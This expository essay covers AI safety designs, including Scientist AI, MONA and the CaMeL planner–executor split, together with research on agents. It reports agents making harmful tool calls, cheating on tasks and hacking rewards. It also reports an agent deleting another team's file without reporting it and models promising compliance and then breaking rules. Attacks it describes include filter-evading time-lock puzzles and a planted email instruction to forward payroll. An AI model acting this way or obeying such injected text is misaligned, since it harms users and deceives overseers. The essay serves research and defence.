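For hard questions, a second network, the Explainer, generates possible explanations. If a user asks why infections rose on one ward, it might suggest that a batch of catheters was faulty or that a new cleaner skipped the sinks. The predictor estimates the probability of each explanation, and the system averages over several sets of explanations. The user can read the explanations and question any of them.

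Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the records and the model, and not on the effects those answers would have, though an honest predictor can still be wrong. The predictor also keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes a plan spanning many conversations harder to pursue.

For this to work, each question needs exactly one correct answer. A question with an impossible premise has none, because calculating the answer would mean dividing by the probability of the premise, which is zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and the system could choose one for its effects. The 2025 proposal therefore has the system reject such questions.

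### What consequence-invariant training rules out

In consequence-invariant training, Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of a predictor's deployed answers from influencing the loss, the procedure that adjusts the network, or the choice of which saved version to release. This applies to the effects anyone expects or wants the answers to have, as well as their actual effects.

Suppose a developer has five versions of a predictor for hospitals. It may release the version that does best on a fixed set of past records. It must not try all five in hospitals and keep the one used in the wards that report the fewest infections, since that would favour any wording that lowers the number reported. It also must not keep the one whose forecasts came true most often in those trials, since that would favour self-fulfilling predictions.

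The predictor can still learn about consequences. Developers can train it to predict what would happen if a hospital published a given forecast, provided they penalise it only for departing from the posterior. They can also record what happened after a forecast and add the outcome to the data for a later training run.

Companies would find the rule hard to follow. They usually improve a product by watching how customers use it, and they drop versions that customers dislike. If a developer trains several predictors every year and continues with whichever sells best, the effects of the predictors' answers shape the next generation.

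The paper also defines the rule mathematically. Let σ be a way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every probability in the prior. Let σ*Q* be the predictor *Q* with its questions relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, *J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*), and a training step is as likely to lead from σ*Q* to σ*Q*′ as from *Q* to *Q*′. Such training can't favour one future over another if they can be exchanged without changing the past or the prior's probabilities.

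Bengio and colleagues illustrate this kind of symmetry with a counter that moves one place left or right at each step. If the predictor forecasts any probability between 25 and 75 per cent for a move to the right, that becomes the true probability, so the predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong. To bring the counter to +5 from any position, it would have to push right at both −3 and +3. A predictor that treats left and right alike can't do this, because if it pushes right at +3 it must push left at −3. It could still hold the counter near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

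So the symmetry only prevents a predictor from steering towards outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart, and many outcomes that matter to people may have none. Symmetrical training also doesn't guarantee a symmetrical predictor, because a network starts out with random errors that favour one side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't fully worked out how it relates to the plain-language rule.

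### Withholding harmful answers

A guardrail checks each answer before the system releases it. People describe a harm, *H*, in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates the probability of *H* twice, once supposing that the system gives the answer and once supposing that it gives none. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a threshold α.

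Suppose α is set at 0.5. An answer that would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so the system would withhold it. An answer that would raise the risk to only 1.2 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by about 0.18, so the system would give it.

The guardrail acts on consequences, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect. This is safe only if giving no answer is the safe choice, which may not be true when a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency. The guardrail also relies on the predictor to estimate the harm of its own answers, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm would let harmful answers through. The safety theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

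### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit *A*, compared with a system that never answers. *A* covers the whole period of use, whereas α covers a single answer. The theorem then compares a group of untrained networks with random initial settings to a group of networks after *t* steps of training.

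Sort all these networks into narrow bands by their loss, so that the networks in each band are about equally far from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step *t*,

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

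The theorem holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of those shares, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If one initial network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by up to a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any level of risk.

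The safety argument as a whole depends on six assumptions:

1. Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training, so *R* is small.
2. Training doesn't favour them within a band, so *C* is small. Training also can't produce a predictor that had no chance of arising from the initial settings.
3. Training is consequence-invariant.
4. Nobody has chosen the prior or the records in order to steer what happens after the system's release.
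5. Training includes enough questions about the harm *H*.
6. A perfect predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

The proof uses only the second assumption, and it requires only that *C* be finite. The other assumptions are either reasons to expect the limit to be low or conditions the limit needs to be meaningful in practice.

Harmful predictors should be rare, the argument goes, because the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually does severe harm to 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

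They offer this number only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. In an actual network, the mistakes could easily have a common cause. For instance, a network that underrates the danger of flattery might approve thousands of harmful messages for that reason. An error that broad would probably raise the loss and move the network to a different band, but *R* is the worst share in any band. They also acknowledge in their appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the mistakes they need barely affect the loss.

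The case for the second assumption is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a network learn quickly also tends to make it underestimate certain harms. Researchers could refute the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. Networks with random settings almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't just generate many accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. The theorem therefore shows which two quantities have to be small, but it doesn't give a value for either.

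The sixth assumption is also substantial, because the risks from individually harmless answers can add up. With α at 0.5, an answer that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of *H* is allowed. Fifty such answers would add 5, raising a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers, but leave the details to later work.

### Honest errors, misuse and agents

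The theorem covers only harm that comes from something like a hidden goal in the predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It measures danger by the posterior, the probability given the available data, so if the records contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, even a perfect predictor may recommend it. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from people misusing accurate answers, questions designed to trick the system, or situations where several predictors affect each other.

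The theorem also doesn't cover agents that people build from the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that a user could build one with a loop like the one that ordered wound dressings. They would have the guardrail check each question and answer, but say technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties.

They also expect developers to build agents around the predictor deliberately. Ordinary code would contain the goal and make the decisions, and the predictor would estimate the effects of each possible action. An inspector could read the code to check the agent's official goal, but that wouldn't by itself make the agent's plans safe, because a strong search for plans that work can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals. They concede that asking for plans could bring back some of the risks of an agent trained on rewards.

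### Can any system be described as a predictor?

Some readers of the 2025 proposal thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. They gave the example of a program trained to rate chess moves. It is a classifier when its user treats the outputs as ratings, but it becomes a chess player when its user plays the top-rated move, even though nothing inside the program has changed. A language model is likewise always predicting the next token, even when it is running an agent, so we learn little about how safe a system is by calling it a predictor.

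Defenders of the design replied that whether a system becomes an agent depends on how training selects its outputs. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is trained on a company's share price. This training selects for whatever moves the price, and a competent system of this kind is almost certain to be a powerful agent. At the other extreme is a system whose training depends only on its outputs and never on what they cause. Even if competent, it would become an agent only by accident. Current language models fall in the middle, since their developers reward them for results on shorter tasks.

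One possible way to tell an oracle from an agent is to change how people will act on its answer. Suppose a hospital tells a system that staff will do the opposite of whatever the system recommends. An agent that wants fewer infections should now recommend the worse wound dressing. An oracle asked which dressing works better should give the same answer as before, because the staff's response doesn't affect which dressing is better. The test fails for self-fulfilling predictions, where people's response to an answer helps make it true.

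The reply is convincing about manipulation but less convincing about plans, because an honest answer to a request for the most effective plan may still describe a harmful plan. Similarly, the chess program's ratings are good enough to win games whether or not the program has winning as a goal.

### Does good prediction need a search for goals?

Another worry is that a system can't predict the world well without planning. Yudkowsky had argued that designing experiments is a kind of planning. In the 2025 proposal, a separate network looks for experiments likely to distinguish between theories. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to have come from catheters or air ducts. Testing catheter tips would give a positive result 90 per cent of the time if catheters were the source and 10 per cent of the time if air ducts were. On average, the result would provide about 0.53 bits of information about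 the source. Swabbing door handles would give a positive result half the time in either case, so it would provide none. The network would rank the catheter test higher, and people would carry it out.

This is still a search, but for information rather than for a change in the world. It needs limits, because a system could gain information in harmful ways, such as by deliberately infecting patients. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to reject dangerous experiments.

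A goal might also arise inside the predictor without anyone putting it there. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory of the world that contained hidden instructions would be longer, and ten extra bits would divide its prior probability by 1,024. The network would also have to use computing power on its hidden plan, which would make its predictions worse. Both reasons are weaker when the ability to plan improves the predictions. To predict a strong chess player, a network needs a way to find strong moves, and the better predictions could outweigh the penalty for extra length. Bengio and colleagues answer that modelling an agent is different from being one. This is true, but it doesn't show that a trained network will keep its models of other agents' planning separate from how it chooses its own answers.

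Training without outcomes might also be inefficient, though nobody has measured this. If a predictor needs far more computing power than an agent to become equally good at finding drugs, the extra computation might bring some agency back.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also raise the possibility that agency emerges almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems. They compare Scientist AI with six other safety methods on seven ways of failing, and judge that it avoids four of them. One of the four is that systems learn good behaviour in training but behave differently elsewhere, which they think affects all six other methods. But this judgement assumes that the design produces a system without agency. They see lower capability as the main weakness of Scientist AI, and expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable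 future. They think publicly funded projects are more likely than private companies to accept this limitation.

### Can a guardrail check a stronger system?

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a filter that checks the actions of other AI systems, including agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what any such filter can do.

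Their main result concerns filters that screen requests before they reach a model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, however many computers someone uses. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and conceals the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or tell the request from a harmless one, so it can't block all such requests without blocking harmless ones too.

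The proof shows only that some models have this weakness, and the model it constructs behaves in a contrived way. The proof also assumes that no undiscovered method can solve time-lock puzzles quickly. The 2025 proposal already requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, which avoids this result. Ball and colleagues reply that if a trustworthy guardrail is that capable, people have little reason to use the untrusted system. They might still have a reason to if the untrusted system already exists, or if it is better at thinking of things to try.

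Another of their results applies even when the filter is more powerful than the model. For any model, there could be a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. Neither the filter nor the models can access the standard directly. As an example of a harm that is hard to judge, they describe a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They conclude that people can sometimes find out whether an action is harmful only by trying it.

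This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which covers only harm that can be predicted from the posterior. If no available method can distinguish the two models' answers, an honest guardrail would have to give both the same estimated risk, so it could only release both or withhold both. The result does limit the theorem's practical value, because it shows that even a very capable and entirely honest predictor may be unable to detect some harms.

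### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has not yet published a test of a trained Scientist AI predictor. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November 2026, by Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues, is about ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, by switching off parts of that activity or adding random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when this happened. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all do this easily, often without a mistake.

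Developers have used the first kind of disturbance during training, so a model that recognises it might be able to tell when it is in training. That would undermine any safety method that assumes a model behaves the same way in training as in use. The experiment supports the case for a system with no reason to behave differently during training, but it doesn't show that LawZero can build one.

In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at a larger scale, using computing resources donated by NVIDIA. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper first test: continuing to train an existing language model with contextualised records and the new objective. If the model became no more truthful, that would be early evidence against the design, although the full version is supposed to be trained from scratch.

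### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

Developers who want a system that acts can't use consequence-invariant training alone, but they can limit which consequences the training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", describes a way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step earns credit for rewards that arrive much later, so the system can learn a series of steps that ends in a high score even if nobody understands why the steps work.

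MONA trains a system on each step separately. The reward for a step is *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Later results don't affect the step's reward.

Suppose an agent has a month to reduce infections and is rewarded according to the figures at the end. It could begin by training staff in catheter care, which would eventually earn 6 points, or by rewording the reporting form so that nurses leave out mild cases, which would eventually earn 9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the change to the form. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the training to help might give it 5 points, and give the new form 0 because it has no obvious use. The agent would learn to train the staff, even if the overseer never realised that the new form would hide mild cases.

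The idea resembles an earlier proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Any foresight about an action's consequences then has to come from the overseer.

MONA does not stop the agent from cheating in a single step. If the agent can word the new form so that the overseer believes the change will help, it earns approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider cheating in one step easier to deal with than cheating spread over many. The method also limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance, so an unusual first step that would halve infections earns no approval if the overseer sees no point in it.

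The rule for Scientist AI forbids developers to reward a predictor for what anyone expects its answers to cause, whereas MONA rewards an agent for what its overseer expects its actions to cause. MONA compensates by having the overseer judge each step before its results are known, so the agent gets no extra reward if a hidden trick succeeds later. MONA is also much easier to adopt. Developers can keep their existing reward, add the overseer's estimate and stop passing credit back from later steps, while Scientist AI needs new data, a new objective and a network trained from scratch.

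## Does the same model behave worse when it can act?

Nobody can yet compare a trained Scientist AI with an agent. But researchers can give the same request to one language model in a chat window and in a scaffold with tools, and see whether its behaviour changes. Most studies of this kind use harmful requests and count how often the model refuses. That measures how well the model resists misuse, not whether it has harmful aims of its own.

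### One request, with and without tools

In July 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues published *Tool Specifications Matter*, which investigates why models refuse harmful requests less often as agents. In their tests, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 58 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 per cent of the same requests as an agent.

The chatbot saw only its default instructions and the user's request. The agent also saw a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool. Each specification gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Pan and colleagues wanted to know which of these additions weakened the refusals.

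They took 400 harmful requests from an existing collection and had another AI rewrite each one as a harmless request that used the same tools. A pair like this might ask the model to send a patient's records to a stranger, and to send them to the patient's doctor. As a model reads a request, it computes a long list of numbers, *h*, which sums up what it has read so far. Pan and colleagues averaged *h* over the harmful chat requests and over the harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, *r*, is called the refusal direction, because earlier research had found that pushing a model's activity along it makes the model refuse. The refusal score of a new request is

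*s* = *h* · *r* / |*r*|.

They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50 per cent would be no better than guessing. For Llama, the figure was 93 per cent in chat. It stayed at 93 when they added the role description, but fell to 89 with the tool-use instructions and to 74 with the tool specifications. Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. Llama's figure was still 92 per cent when they padded the chat version to the length of the agent version.

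The format of the specifications worsened behaviour more than their content did. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as a plain list with the same information, Llama's figure rose from 74 to 89 per cent. When they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it rose only to 78. They suggest that tool-use training repeatedly pairs JSON with action, so the format itself becomes a cue to act.

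To test whether this change inside the model affects its behaviour, they calculated the average shift that the JSON format causes in *h* and subtracted it as the model wrote. Refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 per cent and harmful tool calls fell from 95 to 45 per cent. Subtracting twice as much made 78 per cent of the outputs unusable. So the shift contributes to harmful actions, but subtracting it is too crude a safeguard.

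Pan and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeKeep, in which the same model judges each request before acting, using plain-text descriptions of the tools. If it judges the request safe, the ordinary agent runs with the original tool specifications. Otherwise the program blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a refusal. They tested SafeKeep on AgentHarm, a 2024 collection of harmful tasks for agents. Across four models, the average refusal rate rose from 24 to 71 per cent. Adding the judgement step but keeping the original tool format raised it only to 45 per cent.

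SafeKeep also appears to make models less accurate on harmless requests, a drawback that Pan and colleagues play down. The test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and overall accuracy rose from 61 to 80 per cent. If a harmful request counts as handled correctly only when the model refuses it, these figures imply that accuracy on harmless requests fell from about 98 to 89 per cent. The plain format also didn't increase refusals in every model. GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests with the JSON specifications (66 per cent) than with plain text (57 per cent), although its overall accuracy was lower with JSON.

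Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, broke the change from chatbot to agent into smaller steps. They gave eight open models the AgentHarm requests in five versions. Telling the models that they were agents, without showing them any tools, made little difference. Showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight, even though they were still instructed to reply in words. Telling them to use the tools reduced refusals further. The total drop ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points.

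When the models had tools, they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful before they refused it than in chat, where they refused even mildly harmful ones. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score the chat replies and a program to look for harmful tool calls, so some of the drop could come from the change in scoring. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which might have helped the models notice a problem if left on.

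Both of these studies relied mainly on open models, most of them small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including leading commercial ones. The harmful questions came with pictures, and the tools only helped the models examine the pictures, for example by zooming in or reading text. The models answered in writing with or without tools. Even so, every model refused less often with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

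| Model | Harmful requests | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Tasks with matched harmless versions | 58% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | AgentHarm | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentHarm | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AgentHarm | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentHarm | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Questions about pictures | 69.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Questions about pictures | 79.2% | 74.5% |
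| GPT-5.4 | Questions about pictures | 85.4% | 83.2% |

The commercial models' smaller drops don't show that they are safer agents, because the tools they were given couldn't carry out the harm. When Pan and colleagues gave two commercial models tools that could do so, Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40 per cent of the AgentHarm requests and GPT-5.4-mini refused 39 per cent. Pan and colleagues didn't report how often the two models refuse the same requests in chat.

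Researchers first noticed the problem in 2024. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that in BrowserART, a test of agents that use a web browser, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model refused in chat. People had reworded the requests for the agent, which may explain part of the difference. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of the harmful tasks without any special wording, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Several later models refuse much more often, but all the models in the table still refuse less with tools than without.

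### Saying one thing and doing another

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models on bank transfers. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules when it had no payment tool, but when it had one, it broke them or tried to in 63 per cent of the ordinary cases and in 85 per cent of the cases where the request described the payment as an internal adjustment.

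The paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly in chat, but its results show that Mistral 7B proposed breaking the rules in up to 18 per cent of cases in some categories. The comparison is uneven, because a model without a payment tool can't make a forbidden payment. It still shows that Llama's answers in chat poorly predicted what it would do with the tool.

A model's promises may be no better as a guide to how it will act. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised in every run to follow the rules, but broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. These rates are low, but because every run began with a promise, the promises were no help in predicting which runs would go wrong.

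Cartagena and Teixeira looked for contradictions between what a model said and what it did in a single run. They gave six leading models simulated jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them to do forbidden things, such as retrieving confidential records. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final reply after it had already made the forbidden tool call. Even with extra safety instructions, this happened 219 times, or in about 5 per cent of runs. Some of these models may have opened the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. That would be better than disclosing them, but a manager who read only the reply wouldn't know that the agent had opened them.

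The safety instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31 per cent of runs with neutral instructions and 73 per cent with safety instructions. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80 per cent of runs, mainly because it used no tools at all in 74 per cent. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time, so the differences between models came mostly from how readily they used tools.

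Models can be inconsistent even without tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which models' stated views and their choices disagreed more than 30 per cent of the time in text-only scenarios. Inconsistency also appears in tasks unrelated to safety. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds and found that they often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Some of the gap between words and actions may therefore be due to incompetence.

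Asking models about their conduct afterwards gives mixed results. Cartagena and Teixeira report that in ODCV-Bench, a 2025 test that gives agents performance targets that conflict with ethical or legal rules, models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5 per cent of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it analysed in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

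### How much do agents differ?

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat as agents on 25 ordinary tasks, where cheating means reaching a goal by a route that the task doesn't allow. Nobody asks the models to cheat, so the cheating rate measures what agents do wrong on innocent tasks, which refusal rates can't measure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

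Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Models from the same company also differed widely, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheating in only 8.0 per cent of runs. Gray Swan ran each version of a task just five times, so small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

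All these models were agents, so whether a system can act is a poor predictor of how often it will cheat. For a hospital that has already decided to use an agent, the choice of model could matter more than almost anything else. Still, a low score on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that an earlier version of Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tasks more often than two of OpenAI's previous models. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four safety tests and found that the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

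### Why would tools change a model's behaviour?

If models refuse less as agents because developers haven't trained them to refuse in that setting, more training should fix the problem, and chatbots would no longer be safer in this respect. The difference would last if acting itself makes models less restrained. To explain it, researchers have mostly considered safety training, task length and rewards for finishing tasks.

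The best-supported explanation for the drop in refusals is that safety training is done mostly on conversations. This fits the findings that refusals weaken when the format changes but the tools' meaning doesn't, and that models still detect the harm in requests they don't refuse. If the explanation is correct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in the tool format should refuse about as often as it does in chat. Refusals should also weaken at the point when developers train the model to use tools. Researchers could check the timing by testing saved copies of one model from successive stages of training. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not tell which stage was responsible.

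Longer tasks give a model more chances to do something forbidden. Takehi and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to refuse harmful requests in runs with more tool calls. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that spots a harmful request straight away has no reason to call a tool. They also found stronger evidence: repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 per cent, which suggests that models partly lose track of the request as material accumulates.

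But most of the drop that Pan and Rodríguez found appears before the model has taken a single step, so length can't explain it. If length were the main cause, a one-step task would show no drop, and a chatbot would refuse as rarely as the agent after an equally long conversation.

Rewards for finishing tasks are a more natural explanation for cheating, because reinforcement learning strengthens any method that raises the score. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, so agents also copy what they see.

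Clear rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. The overall drop suggests that many models cheat partly because nobody has told them what is forbidden. The remaining cheating could be a habit from training.

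If rewards cause the cheating, it should increase as developers train a model longer on automatically scored tasks, and decrease if they also reward the model for admitting when it couldn't finish. The same model should also cut corners in chat when a program will score its written answer. If it cheated as readily there as on agent tasks, that would be strong evidence that the score matters more than the ability to act.

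There is little evidence that acting as such makes models behave worse. Telling a model that it was an agent barely changed its refusals, and tools that could only examine a picture still weakened them. Models also differ so much that training must be able to largely offset or amplify any effect of acting. The most direct test would be to ask a model to write the same instruction twice, for example to transfer money from a patient's account. The model would be told once that a program will carry out the instruction immediately, and once that a person will only read it. The format, task length and reward would be identical. If the model refused less often when it expected the program to act, acting itself would matter. None of these studies varied only whether the model expected its instruction to be carried out.

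## Does splitting an AI agent into a planner and an executor make it safer?

Developers who want a system that acts can still have one component write a plan and another carry it out. Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from computer security, where researchers use it against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page in the hope that an AI agent will follow them.

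### Deciding the steps in advance

Most agents, like the loop that ordered wound dressings, decide one step at a time. The result of each step is added to the text the model uses to choose the next one, so anyone who can write something the agent will read may be able to influence what it does.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes the full list of actions before it sees any outside text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the assistant won't follow it, because the plan is already fixed. The entry could still change the contents of the email, since they come from the calendar.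 *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the principle as planning in a trusted state and then holding the plan fixed.

### How CaMeL handles a planted instruction

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a stricter version of this split. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models with different powers. As Ma, Li and colleagues explain in *AutoDojo* (2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to fulfil it. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against human-written rules.

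Suppose a hospital manager asks the system to find out from the supplier's latest email when the dressings will arrive, and to tell Priya on the ward. The privileged model might write this program:

```
mail = latest_email("dressings supplier")
date = quarantined_model("When will the order arrive?", mail)
address = staff_directory("Priya")
send_email(address, "The dressings will arrive on " + date)
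```

An attacker has added a line to the supplier's email that tells any AI assistant to forward the staff payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read this line alongside the manager's request and might obey it. In CaMeL, the following happens instead:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as coming from outside the hospital.
2. The quarantined model reads the email, including the planted line. It can't open the payroll file or send anything, so the most it can do is return a wrong answer.
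3. The interpreter stores the answer as *date*, with the same outside label. The privileged model never reads it, so the planted line can't persuade that model to write a different program.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the rules. The address came from the staff directory, and this hospital allows outside text in messages to its own staff, so the message goes to Priya.

The labels matter more when outside text supplies something dangerous. If the manager had asked the system to pay the invoice in the email, the account number would have come from the email too. The program would be the same whether the number belonged to the supplier or to a thief, so a fixed plan alone wouldn't prevent the theft. The labels let the hospital block payments to any account number from outside, or require the manager to confirm them.

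### How much work does CaMeL still get done?

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking travel. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in early tests. Ma and colleagues later ran 57 of the tasks with five newer or cheaper models, with and without CaMeL. They tried two kinds of planted instructions, one fixed and one that adapted to the defence, and the table shows the higher of the two success rates.

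| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

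CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the models completed between a third and three fifths fewer tasks with it. That might be worthwhile for GPT-4o-mini, since more than half of the attacks succeeded against it without CaMeL. Nearly all of them failed against Claude Haiku 4.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL lowered its task completion by 30 percentage points and added very little protection. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a model follows it, but rewording doesn't bypass a rule about where an account number came from.

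Less strict designs let agents complete more tasks. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, blocks an action if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted text. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE lowered the task completion rate by 7 percentage points, compared with 40 for CaMeL, but it let through up to 6.4 per cent of the attacks.

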